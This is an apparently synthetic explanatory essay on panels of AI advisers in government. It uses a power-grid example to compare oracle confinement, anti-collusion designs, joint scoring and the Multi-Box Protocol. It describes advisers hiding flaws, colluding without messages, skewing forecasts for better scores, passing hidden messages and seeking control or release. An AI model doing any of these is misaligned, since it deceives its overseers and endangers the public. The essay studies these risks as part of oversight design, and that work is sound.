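# Panels of AI advisers in government: coordination, independence and the risks of delegation

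## What a panel of AI advisers is and what it assumes

A panel of AI advisers is a group of AI systems that a decision-maker consults on the same decision. The advisers answer questions or comment on proposals but do not carry them out. The idea came from AI safety researchers who wanted to know how people could use AI systems more capable than themselves without having to trust any one of them. Governments have since taken an interest in AI advice. The Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, for example, has given AI an advisory role.

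In a hypothetical case, a company asks the government for permission to connect a new AI model it has built to the national power grid, where the model would forecast demand and send instructions to power stations. The company's own tests went well. The model could make electricity cheaper and steadier, but whole cities could lose power if it fails in service. The minister who must decide cannot test the model personally, and the minister's engineers have never worked with one like it. The minister asks a panel of five AI advisers whether to allow the connection.

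Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that AI advisers with reliable and shared methods for finding the truth would probably identify threats to humanity's survival and help people coordinate a response. But the ability that makes an adviser useful also makes it hard to check. If the ministry's engineers could verify every step of an adviser's reasoning about the grid, the ministry would have less need of the adviser. Proposals for panels try to address this by limiting what each adviser can do and having the advisers check one another.

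### Limits on an adviser

A constrained adviser is one whose designers have deliberately limited it. The limits guard against different dangers, and a ministry could combine them.

One limit is to have the adviser only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad aims without waiting for orders. An oracle can recommend connecting the model, but a person has to connect it. This safeguard is incomplete, because the minister could ask for step-by-step instructions or a finished control program and use them without understanding them. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that each type of system could more or less imitate the others. They differ mainly in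 the precautions that people can take with them.

Operators remove an adviser's power to act by taking away its passwords, its network connection and any machinery it could control. Instructions alone do not remove that power, because an adviser told only to answer questions may still hold a password to the ministry's network. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confining such systems, favours crude barriers over sophisticated ones. A very capable system might hack an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it could not break down a wall.

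If operators reset an adviser after every question, it has no lasting memory, so it can less easily pursue a plan over many answers that are each harmless on their own. Bostrom gives a subtler reason for the reset: an oracle that aims for the best possible accuracy across all the questions it will ever receive has an incentive to steer people towards easy ones. That incentive disappears if its only goal is to answer the current question and its run ends there.

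Operators can also restrict what an adviser knows, so that it has less material to manipulate people with. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks this below resetting, because a very capable system could infer a lot from the question itself. Asking about the grid, for example, reveals that the company has a working model and that the government is considering it. The paper makes an exception where several oracles answer the same question, because they are less likely to choose the same lie if none of them knows what motivates the others.

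Finally, operators can restrict the form of the answer. An adviser that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need much longer to persuade anyone of anything. But the minister would then learn only that an adviser recommends against the connection, not which part of the grid it predicts will fail.

### How an oracle could still steer people

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the oracle at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Part of the oracle's appeal was that people who disagree about politics or morals could agree that a safe one stays confined and answers accurately, even though they would want very different things from an AI system that acts in the world.

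Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering questions well requires goals, since a system has to plan how to acquire knowledge and choose one answer from all the possible responses. He was replying to the further claim that a system that only answers questions would need no goals, and so could have no bad ones. An adviser on the grid has to choose which failures to examine and which to mention, and whatever governs those choices also shapes the advice.

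Confining an AI does not remove this influence. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recounts an informal experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and five other people played its gatekeepers, each of whom stood to gain $10 by refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky persuaded three of them to let it out. We cannot estimate a failure rate for real systems from five role-plays between humans, but they show that conversation alone can persuade a gatekeeper whose only task is to refuse.

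In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) reduce the problem to a simple model. They assume that the oracle is perfectly confined, so it affects the world only through its answers. They also assume that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it, and that release brings the oracle its highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then give that answer, whatever the question. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe under them should also be safe in easier conditions.

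Their first remedy is the "counterfactual oracle", which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose the minister wants a forecast of some quantity F, such as the number of power cuts next year. On a few occasions, chosen at random, the system hides the oracle's answer o from everyone, waits for the year to pass and scores the answer automatically. On all other occasions the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone sees what it wrote. The reward is therefore

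R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is a scoring rule that an honest forecast maximises, such as −(F − o)². Persuading a reader earns nothing, so the oracle does best by reporting the value of F it expects in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

That world can differ from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that stayed hidden, but not for those that people saw. A forecast of few power cuts could similarly turn out wrong if it led the ministry to spend less on backup generators.

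The design is also harder to use with several oracles. If the first oracle's answer stays hidden and the ministry then puts the same question to a second, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second oracle in that case. A ministry that wants five opinions on one forecast would have to work around that rule.

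Their other remedy is the "low-bandwidth oracle", which chooses from a short list of answers that its operators believe are safe. Adding oracles complicates this remedy too. Suppose that messages of up to five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. The operators might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is sound if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise, the two oracles could give answers that are harmless separately but dangerous when combined. Short messages from five advisers can pose the same risk, since the minister reads all five.

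### Bostrom's comparison of several oracles

People can sometimes check an oracle's answers instead of trusting them. A mathematical proof, for example, may be very hard to find but easy to verify. For questions that take more work to check, Bostrom suggests verifying a random sample of the answers. This works only if people could in principle verify any of the answers, because a deceptive oracle might be truthful only on the questions they can verify. The grid decision is hard to check because the minister cannot wait to see whether the model is safe in service without taking the risk that it is not.

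In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a partial answer, which is to build several oracles with slightly different code and information, ask them all the same question, and show people the answer only if all the oracles agree. The operators stop the oracles from communicating and hide some details of each one's construction from the others. The argument rests on what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that parties can settle on without talking because it stands out. There are many ways to deceive the minister about the grid, and oracles that cannot confer may not pick the same one. The truth is a single answer that all of them can find, so their agreement is some evidence that the answer is true.

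Bostrom claims only that the method could "slightly mitigate" the danger of manipulation. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes the same arrangement and groups it with other checks and balances that are "probably too uncertain to rely on". The strength of the argument also depends on the question. If the minister asks for a detailed plan to protect the grid, honest advisers may produce five different plans, so disagreement is weak evidence of dishonesty. If the minister asks only whether to approve the connection, there is just one false answer, so dishonest advisers could agree by accident. The method suits questions that have one true answer and many possible false ones, such as which component of the grid would fail first.

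### Four ways to use a panel

Comparing answers is a form of voting in which each adviser answers separately and the minister counts the results. Bostrom's version requires unanimity, so a single adviser can block an answer. A majority rule produces an answer more often, but it lets three advisers outvote two who have noticed something real. Voting is the easiest use of a panel to combine with separation, meaning that the advisers have no channel for passing information to one another.

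The minister could instead have the advisers debate. One argues for connecting the model, another argues against it, and each responds to the other's points. The minister sees reasons as well as verdicts, and one adviser may expose another's misleading claim. But the advisers have to read each other's statements, which makes them less separate, and the result depends on how well the minister can judge an argument about power engineering.

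A third use gives the advisers different jobs. A proposer drafts the conditions under which the company may connect its model, a critic looks for ways those conditions could fail, and a monitor tracks the model's performance after approval and reports to the ministry. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, recommends such a division, with people choosing between plans. Dividing the jobs gives the critic a reason to find fault that a second proposer might lack. It also leaves the minister exposed if one adviser does its job badly. If the critic misses a flaw, for example, the other advisers may not be looking for it.

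Advisers can also review one another, with none of them assigned a fixed role as critic. All five write an opinion on the grid, and each then comments on the other four. Bostrom mentions peer review among oracles but says it gives no protection if all of them fail in the same way, as they might if their designers had given them all the same faulty definition of a satisfactory solution.

A ministry can combine these methods, for example by collecting separate votes before letting the advisers argue. This would preserve a record of what each adviser concluded before it saw the others' reasoning.

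### Three assumptions

Whichever method the minister chooses, the case for consulting a panel assumes that the advisers do not collude, that they do not all make the same mistakes, and that people still make the final decision.

Advisers collude when they act together against the purposes or rules of the people they serve, either by exchanging messages or simply by making matching choices. Shared mistakes are a different problem and involve no bad intent. Researchers call errors correlated when advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions, whether or not they communicate. Errors are statistically independent when one adviser's mistake makes it no more likely that another is wrong on the same question.

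Advisers can be separate without being statistically independent, though everyday speech uses "independent" for both. Suppose the ministry runs its five advisers on separate computers that cannot communicate. All five learned about power grids from the same engineering literature, which contains little about what happens when two major lines fail during a heatwave. Even though the separation works perfectly, all five overlook that danger and tell the minister that the connection is safe.

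Suppose each adviser on a panel of five is wrong on one yes-or-no question in ten. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on about 0.9% of questions, and all five will be wrong on one question in 100,000. Now suppose each adviser is still wrong on one question in ten, but one question in twenty misleads all five, and their remaining errors are independent. Testing the advisers one at a time would reveal no change, but a majority is now wrong on about 5.1% of questions, and the panel is unanimous on nearly all of those.

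Advisers can collude even when their knowledge differs widely. Suppose the ministry picks specialists in power engineering, computer security, energy markets, law and accident investigation. Each finds a different serious flaw in the company's model. But training has left all five preferring to give AI systems wider access to infrastructure, and each expects the others to share that preference, so all five conceal the flaws and recommend approval. They don't need to exchange messages to do this, because "approve" is the obvious answer for each of them. Choosing advisers with different expertise does not prevent this kind of collusion, just as cutting the connections between computers did not fill the gap in the engineering literature.

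The assumption that people keep the decision can fail even when the advisers are honest and correct. Delegation, which means handing a task, a judgment or a decision to an AI system, comes in degrees. The minister may begin by asking the advisers to summarise the evidence, later ask them to rank the options, and end by signing whatever the panel recommends. The minister has the same legal power throughout but uses less and less of it. Even a conscientious minister sees only what the advisers report. *Superintelligence 15* raises this difficulty for AI systems that describe the likely results of a plan before carrying it out. The description must leave out a great deal, so people may notice a troubling detail only if the system points it out. A ministry that has relied on its panel for years may also have no engineers left who could make the decision without it. *Risks and mitigation strategies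 for Oracle AI* lists such dependence among the dangers of a confined system, which could become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off.

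## The case for many advisers that check each other

A finance ministry does not have to trust every clerk who handles public money, because others approve the payments and audit the accounts. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could rely on very capable AI systems in much the same way. A set of AI advisers could give trustworthy answers even if no single adviser deserves trust.

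Drexler was answering a common objection to oracles, that an adviser far more capable than people might deceive them and that adding more advisers would not help because they would collude. He accepts that any adviser might deceive people and might gain from collusion, and asks how people could arrange the advisers so that deception fails. He assumes that developers can build systems able to answer such hard questions, and that they can control what information reaches each system during training and use. Several of his safeguards depend on the second assumption because they consist of withholding information.

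Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates an argument that, he recalls, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish around 1990. If Drexler is right, people can put very capable AI systems to work on dangerous problems, including AI safety itself, without waiting for a perfectly trustworthy system. For example, one system could look for ways to upset the military balance between countries while a rival looks for ways to defend it. Drexler still wants researchers to make each system as trustworthy as they can, partly because that makes the systems more useful.

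### Who proposes, chooses, executes and oversees

Drexler divides a large task into four jobs. The job of proposing goes to AI models, which compete to write plans and criticise each other's. For the power grid, one model might propose connecting the company's system to a single region. Another might propose letting the system forecast demand for a year while human operators keep control of the power stations.

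The minister chooses a plan with the help of a panel of advisers that compete to find problems in the options. Specialised AI agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. One might install the link to a substation while another tests the emergency cut-off. Other AI systems oversee the work by comparing it with the budget, the timetable and the regulations, and they report to people, who can change the plan.

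The system that writes a plan therefore does not approve it, carry it out or report on its results. To keep a weakness in the grid plan hidden, the proposer would need the critics to miss it and the monitors not to report the trouble it caused. Drexler adds in *The Open Agency Model* that a planning model need not have lasting aims of its own. It can work like an image generator, which produces many results on request, most of which the user throws away. Such a planner treats a goal as a request, so it has no old goal to defend when the minister sets a new one.

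The same essay warns that one large model could in principle fill all four roles. A ministry that did this would in effect have one adviser. Dividing the work still makes plans visible and limits each step, but it offers little protection against collusion unless the systems in the different roles can disagree.

Another problem, raised by a reader of the essay, is that choosing between finished plans gives the planners very little information about what people want. A minister who picks one plan out of eight conveys three bits, and even a choice from four billion plans conveys only 32, while a single plan contains many thousands of bits. The reader suggested that the minister give repeated feedback on pairs of plans instead. That would give the minister more influence over the result, but it would also turn one decision into a long series, which Drexler counts among the conditions that help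 advisers collude.

### Six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it

The 2019 report listed five pairs of opposed conditions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* has six, because Drexler later added a pair on communication.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few advisers | Many advisers |
| A plot can succeed without everyone | A plot fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar advisers, with shared histories and objectives | Different advisers, some with opposed objectives |
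| Any adviser can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that others can observe | Single decisions, with most actions hidden |
| Advisers all know that these circumstances hold | Advisers lack shared knowledge of their circumstances |

Drexler argues that good engineers would choose most of the right-hand column anyway. Several competing proposers give better answers than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that starts afresh on each problem gives more stable results, and engineers would naturally give each system only the information its task needs. A government would therefore give up little to get the protection.

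### What a government could impose

The ministry could consult twenty advisers about the grid instead of five. A plot would then need more participants, and any of them might expose the false answer. But the extra advisers help only if they can choose differently. Twenty copies of one model, given the same question and the same information, would tend to make the same choice.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives a commercial example of how much a newcomer can matter. Three French mobile operators had avoided selling low-cost plans, which would have drawn customers away from their expensive ones. In 2012 a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market with no expensive plans to protect, and the other three launched low-cost brands to keep their customers. An adviser added to the panel would likewise need to have no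 stake in the existing arrangement.

The ministry also sets the voting rule, which determines how much one adviser's refusal to collude matters. Under majority rule, three of five advisers can collude to approve the connection, but if any adviser can block it, all five must collude.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, define this idea as a formal property of decision procedures. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before it, that agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A procedure has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can produce. To guard against k colluding agents, a designer needs (k + 1)-oversight, so that at least one agent outside the colluding group could have prevented the harm.

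In Mohsen and Naumov's example, six factories stand around three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if all four factories on its shore choose it. One AI agent picks the lakes for the first three factories, and a second agent then picks for the other three. Either agent can save all the fish on its own by sending its three factories' waste to three different lakes, so the arrangement has two-oversight. Splitting the same choices among three agents can also achieve two-oversight, but gives no more protection. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough to achieve it.

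Simply adding advisers therefore protects the ministry less than it seems to. A panel of five in which each adviser can block the connection has five-oversight and can withstand four colluders. A panel of fifty that decides by majority may have no adviser who can prevent a bad approval on their own. However, a veto also lets one mistaken or hostile adviser stop a useful model from being connected to the grid. The ministry could reduce this risk by treating an objection as a reason to investigate before deciding.

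Competition authorities reward cartel members that report the cartel. MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel with other European truck makers. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI agents, in which the first to report collusion avoids all penalties and later ones receive less leniency. They also warn that agents might file false reports against rivals, retaliate in later rounds against an agent that reported, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. A human whistleblower can hand over emails, but an AI system may have only a claim about its own workings that nobody can verify.

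A verifier outside the panel can do some of this checking against its own standard. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (2025), a verifier that compared prescriptions with trusted medical guidelines restored the accuracy that colluding AI assistants had destroyed.

A ministry can limit communication between advisers by running them on separate computers and sending every document through an official. It has to loosen these limits if the advisers are to review each other's work. The limits also conflict with rewards for defectors, because an adviser that knows nothing about the others has no plot to report and can defect only by giving a true answer that contradicts theirs. That may be enough if the ministry investigates every contradiction. Experiments are needed to find out whether advisers can signal to each other in other ways.

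Finally, the ministry could make each consultation a single decision by having the grid panel's advisers submit sealed answers and then erasing their memories. Sealed bids make cartel agreements harder to enforce in auctions. In an open auction with rising bids, cartel members can see when a partner breaks the agreement and immediately bid against it. In a sealed auction, the partner can break the agreement and win before the others find out.

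This is easier for one decision than for a policy that lasts years. The minister will want advice again when the company asks to extend its model to a second region. Even if no adviser remembers the first consultation, the briefing papers may describe it. A government that has to explain its decisions in public cannot keep every action hidden, and the developers may train later versions of the advisers on press reports about which one objected.

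### What it could only hope for

A ministry can buy advisers from different companies and give them opposed tasks, such as defending the connection and looking for reasons to refuse it. But it cannot inspect the objectives each system acquired in training, so a critic told to find flaws may still report only minor ones. Using several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one adviser will report serious flaws, and Idowu and colleagues cite work in which more varied algorithms reduced collusion among AI agents. However, suppliers may train on much the same text and copy each other's methods, so the fact that systems come from different companies is only weak evidence that their objectives differ.

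The ministry also has little control over the last condition, a lack of shared knowledge. Officials can hide from each adviser how many others there are, who built them and which answers the ministry will check. But the advisers may all have learned from public documents how governments usually run such panels, including any law that requires, for example, five advisers from five suppliers.

Drexler considers a worst case in which very capable systems infer a great deal from very little, including that others like them exist, and their reasoning leads them all to collude. He replies that such systems would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including rivals and judges with opposed roles, and would conclude that joint deception was risky or impossible. This reply holds only if those other systems really are different. If the critics and judges share the proposers' hidden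 preferences, a capable proposer would correctly infer that the deception was safe.

Drexler places the burden of proof on people who expect collusion. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". To dismiss panels altogether, a critic has to show that collusion would defeat every possible arrangement, whereas Drexler needs only one that works and that people can build. This is a fair point against a blanket dismissal, but it does little to help a minister decide whether a particular panel works.

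### The chance that every adviser stays silent

Some simple arithmetic shows why Drexler puts weight on numbers and defectors. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real advisers. Suppose that twenty advisers could get a dangerous connection approved by hiding the same flaw, and that one truthful report would stop them. If each adviser independently exposes the plot with probability p, the chance that all stay silent is

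(1 − p)²⁰

With p = 0.05, the chance that all 20 advisers stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the plot fails nearly two times in three even though each adviser is almost certain to stay silent. With p = 0.2, the chance that all 20 stay silent is about 0.01. With only five advisers, the chance of silence rises to 0.77 when p = 0.05 and 0.33 when p = 0.2. The ministry would need 90 advisers to bring the chance of silence below 0.01 when p = 0.05.

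The calculation also suggests why a plot might never start. Suppose an adviser would gain as much from the plot's success as it would lose from exposure. Joining is then worthwhile only if the other nineteen are more likely than not to all stay silent. If each of them exposes the plot with probability 0.05, they all stay silent with probability 0.38, and joining isn't worthwhile. If each exposes it with probability 0.03, they all stay silent with probability 0.56, and joining is worthwhile. A small change in how likely the advisers think the others are to stay silent can therefore determine whether the plot is worth attempting, which is why Drexler wants to keep them uncertain about their circumstances.

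This argument depends on the advisers choosing independently. If twenty identical advisers always make the same choice, the probability that they all stay silent is 0.95, and adding more of them doesn't lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his reply to Drexler, disputes the assumption of independence because he expects very capable systems to predict each other's choices and side with each other.

The ministry must also handle false alarms. If each of the twenty advisers wrongly reports a plot in one consultation out of twenty, the ministry will receive at least one false report in about 64% of honest consultations. Sensitivity to defectors is useful only if officials can check fairly easily whether a report is true.

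### Scoring rival advisers against each other

Drexler's conditions make it hard for advisers to act together, but an adviser acting alone may also have a reason to mislead. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) examines one such reason, which applies even to an adviser that cares only about the accuracy of its forecasts.

Suppose the minister asks one adviser for a forecast for each of two plans, gradual connection and immediate connection. A plan succeeds if the company's model runs for a year without causing a major power cut. The adviser knows that the gradual plan would succeed with probability 0.6 and the immediate plan with probability 0.05. The minister chooses the plan with the higher forecast and scores the adviser on that plan when the year is over.

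In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, a visible profit forecast changed the profit. Separate forecasts for each plan solve this problem, because the adviser's forecasts affect the grid through the minister's choice of plan, and each forecast already assumes the minister has chosen that plan. But the adviser can now gain by influencing which plan the minister chooses.

Suppose the minister uses the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what actually happened. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. On a plan that the minister is certain to carry out, an honest forecast earns the best expected score. If the adviser is honest about both plans, the minister picks the gradual one, and the adviser's expected score is

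0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.67

Now suppose that the adviser falsely gives the gradual plan a 0.02 chance of success but is honest about the immediate plan. The minister picks the immediate plan, and the adviser's expected score is

0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20

The adviser gains about 0.47 by lying, because a near-certain failure is easier to forecast than a plan with an uncertain outcome. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries the gradual plan.

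Hudson gives a similar example from an intensive care unit. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. A forecaster that seeks only accuracy does best by claiming that death is even more likely with the extra care than without it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster is right nine times out of ten.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can solve this for a lone adviser if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. The ministry could reward good outcomes directly, but it would then have to state exactly how much it values every outcome. It could also choose at random, giving every option some chance, but it would then have to be willing to carry out the immediate connection if that option were drawn.

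Hudson's remedy is to score two advisers against each other:

payment to adviser 1 = log score of adviser 1 − log score of adviser 2

Adviser 2 receives the negative of Adviser 1's payment, so the payments always add up to zero. If both advisers are honest, each expects a payment of zero whichever plan the minister chooses. Steering the minister towards the predictable plan raises both scores equally, so neither adviser gains from it. With more than two advisers, each receives its own score minus the average score of the others.

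The minister also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main result, the minister takes the most favourable forecast for each plan and then chooses the plan whose forecast is best. This rule, which Hudson (2024) calls "optimistic" in the preprint of the paper, allows one honest adviser to keep a good plan in contention when the other has understated its merits.

Suppose both advisers falsely give the gradual plan a 0.02 chance of success, so the minister picks the immediate plan and both advisers expect zero. If adviser 1 switches to its honest forecast of 0.6, the minister picks the gradual plan instead. Adviser 1 then expects a log score of −0.67, while adviser 2, whose forecast is still 0.02, expects about −2.36. The difference, about 1.68, is adviser 1's gain and adviser 2's loss, so each adviser has a reason to break an agreement to lie. Exaggerating a plan's chances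 also fails. If adviser 2 gives the immediate plan a 0.9 chance of success and the minister therefore picks it, an honest adviser 1 can expect to gain about 1.99, because the plan will probably go badly.

Hudson proves that this works for any panel of two or more advisers that all know the true chances. In every equilibrium, the minister picks the best plan and every adviser reports honestly on it. An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no adviser could do better by changing only its own. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum payments of this type can produce this result. A ministry is therefore unlikely to get these incentives by accident, for instance by rewarding whichever adviser has the best record.

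The method can handle long lists of plans because the minister can ask the advisers to compare one half of the list with the other, keep the better half and repeat. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 plans to one. But the plans have to be specific. If "gradual connection" leaves the pace open, an adviser's forecast could influence the pace that the engineers later choose, and the adviser could again gain by steering.

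### What joint scoring needs in order to work

The minister has to keep to the rule even when the forecasts disagree, which is difficult if one adviser predicts success and the other a blackout. Averaging the forecasts would feel safer. Hudson proves that averaging works with two advisers if the minister's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest adviser may not be able to raise the average enough to save a plan that the others have forecast too pessimistically. Averaging works for larger panels if the honest advisers can act together, or if the minister sometimes leaves one adviser out of the average at random. The first solution is hard to reconcile with Drexler's advice to keep advisers apart.

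The advisers also have to care more about their scores than about the decision. Suppose both want the immediate plan approved because it gives an AI system control of the whole grid. If both give it a 0.9 chance, they tie at zero. Either could earn about 1.99 by being honest, but the score will not deter them from exaggerating if they value approval more than that. Joint scoring removes the temptation created by rewarding accuracy, but not the goals that advisers already have.

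The most demanding assumption is that all advisers know the true chances. Drexler instead wants advisers with different knowledge, and the two proposals can conflict. Suppose four advisers don't know about a fault in the control software and give the gradual plan a 0.8 chance, while the fifth knows about the fault and gives it 0.05. Under the optimistic rule, the minister follows the most favourable forecast and connects the model. The fifth adviser later receives an excellent score, but its warning had no effect on the decision. Under Drexler's conditions, it would have stopped the approval.

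Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences used forecasts to choose actions. Hudson designed the training so that forecasting models could benefit from influencing the choice. Models scored individually became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

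In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training that made two slightly different forecasts from the same model compete removed more of the manipulation, and did so faster, than training in which forecasts could not influence the choice. This is encouraging because a developer may not know whether a model has learned to manipulate. But the simulation used small networks, and the competing forecasts came from a single model. Hudson suggests studying real-world data and advisers with different information next.

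The ministry can score a forecast of next year's power cuts, but it cannot score a thirty-year forecast in time to influence the adviser that made it. Scoring also does not deter an adviser if the plan's failure would leave nobody able to collect the results.

### The Multi-Box Protocol

Drexler and Hudson both leave the decision with a person. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes taking people out of the checking. The protocol is for AI systems that surpass every human at every mental task. Operators would keep several of these systems in separate "boxes", unable to talk to people or directly to each other. Each system would modify itself until it was "aligned", meaning roughly that it had the values people want it to have, and then try to prove this to the others.

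Each system can submit a proof that it is aligned, and external monitors attach a description of its hardware and software. The other systems judge whether the proof is valid. They also judge requests for self-modification and reports of hidden messages. They can read all of these but not each other's judgments, so they can't copy one another. Correct judgments raise a system's reputation. A system leaves its box only if it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

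Because the protocol has no human judge, it needs another way to decide which judgments are correct. Negozio relies on the idea behind Bostrom's comparison of oracles, which is that systems that cannot confer are more likely to agree on the truth than on the same lie. The protocol finds the largest group of systems in which every pair agrees often enough, and treats the majority view of this "consistent group" as the truth.

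Negozio supports this with a proof. Suppose that each honest system gives the wrong yes-or-no judgment 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two honest systems then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The proof assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, as it would by chance. Over many judgments, the gap between that 50% and the 82% for honest pairs becomes clear. For a panel of five and a threshold of 66% agreement, Negozio's formula implies that 169 judgments are enough to identify the honest systems with at least 99% probability.

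The protocol depends mainly on the coin-toss assumption, which dishonest systems could plausibly violate. Suppose three of five systems share the goal of giving AI systems more freedom and approve every request that would do so. They would agree with each other on all those requests without exchanging a message. If such requests make up enough of the record, these three become the consistent group, and the protocol treats the two honest systems as wrong and lowers their reputations.

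A system that lies rarely would also escape notice, and it could save its lies for the proofs that matter most. If it judges honestly 95% of the time and gives the opposite answer the rest of the time, it agrees with an honest system on about 79% of judgments, well above the threshold.

Negozio's treatment of secret messages has a similar gap. A system earns a very large reward for exposing a hidden message, and the protocol terminates the sender. Negozio reasons that if a message goes undetected, nobody has received it. But an accomplice could read the message, act on it and never report it.

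As an extra precaution, Negozio suggests running several independent groups in parallel. When each group has a system ready for release, the systems inspect one another's full records, and none is released until all approve. One honest inspector could stop the release of the others. This is a strong form of the sensitivity to defectors that Drexler describes. A minister could do the same for the grid by having a second panel, from different suppliers, review the first panel's work before approving the connection.

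The protocol works only if the systems differ enough that dishonest ones cannot match each other's lies. Negozio treats the creation of such systems as out of scope and assumes that developers can make them different enough through their architecture, algorithms or training. The protocol does not test whether developers have succeeded. Agreement between the systems cannot serve as a test, because systems with the same bias would also agree.

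## The case that capable advisers would side with each other

Drexler argues that people can arrange a panel so that a plot among its advisers fails. When he posted the argument on an AI safety forum in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent advisers would cooperate with each other whatever the arrangement. Yudkowsky had in mind twenty systems far more intelligent than any person, and accepted that weaker ones might fail to cooperate.

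### Yudkowsky's reply to Drexler

Suppose that twenty advisers on the power grid have unrelated goals. For example, one wants more computing power and another wants measurements of the grid under stress. None of them gets what it wants while people control the grid. If all twenty hide the flaw in the company's model and the minister approves the model, they can divide control of the grid so that each gets some of what it wants. They can therefore all prefer hiding the flaw to reporting it, even though they share no goal.

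Each adviser then has to judge whether the others will stay silent. Yudkowsky expects a very capable adviser to consider the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and join in if the estimate is high enough. People can't take part in such a deal because they can't predict the advisers well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky points out, they wouldn't need a panel, because they could bargain with a single adviser or build one they knew would cooperate with them.

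The ministry also has to design the panel before it knows how the advisers might collude. It can cut network connections, erase memories and reward defectors, but these measures block only the routes to collusion that people have already thought of. Advisers much more intelligent than the designers may find others.

Yudkowsky's second step affects the calculation of whether to join a plot. In the example of twenty advisers, joining is worthwhile only if each of the others has less than about a 3.6% chance of exposing the plot. That calculation treats the probability as fixed, but for advisers that reason about each other it depends on their expectations, which can be self-fulfilling. If they all expect 3%, joining is worthwhile, so they have less reason to expose the plot and the probability falls further. If they all expect 5%, joining isn't worthwhile and the plot collapses. Yudkowsky's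 argument requires the advisers to settle on silence, and his main reason for thinking they would is that silence leaves them all better off.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also expect that AI systems could collude without being programmed to, simply by pursuing their goals competently. They suggest that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, through fast communication, techniques for inspecting each other's workings, or better ways of making decisions. A ministry could remove the first advantage by separating the advisers and limit the second by keeping each adviser's code secret, but neither measure would affect the third.

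### Why rivals can still gain from a deal

Another participant in the forum discussion objected that systems with different goals are rivals. If two of them have far-reaching plans for the universe, only one can carry out its plan, so any alliance between them lasts only until one is strong enough to break it.

The objection treats the systems as players in a constant-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. One player's gain is then always the other's loss. Chess is constant-sum if a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point to each player, and the two players have nothing to bargain over. Two advisers that want control of the grid for different purposes are in another position:

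| Outcome | Adviser A | Adviser B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets control of the grid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B gets control of the grid | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People keep control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

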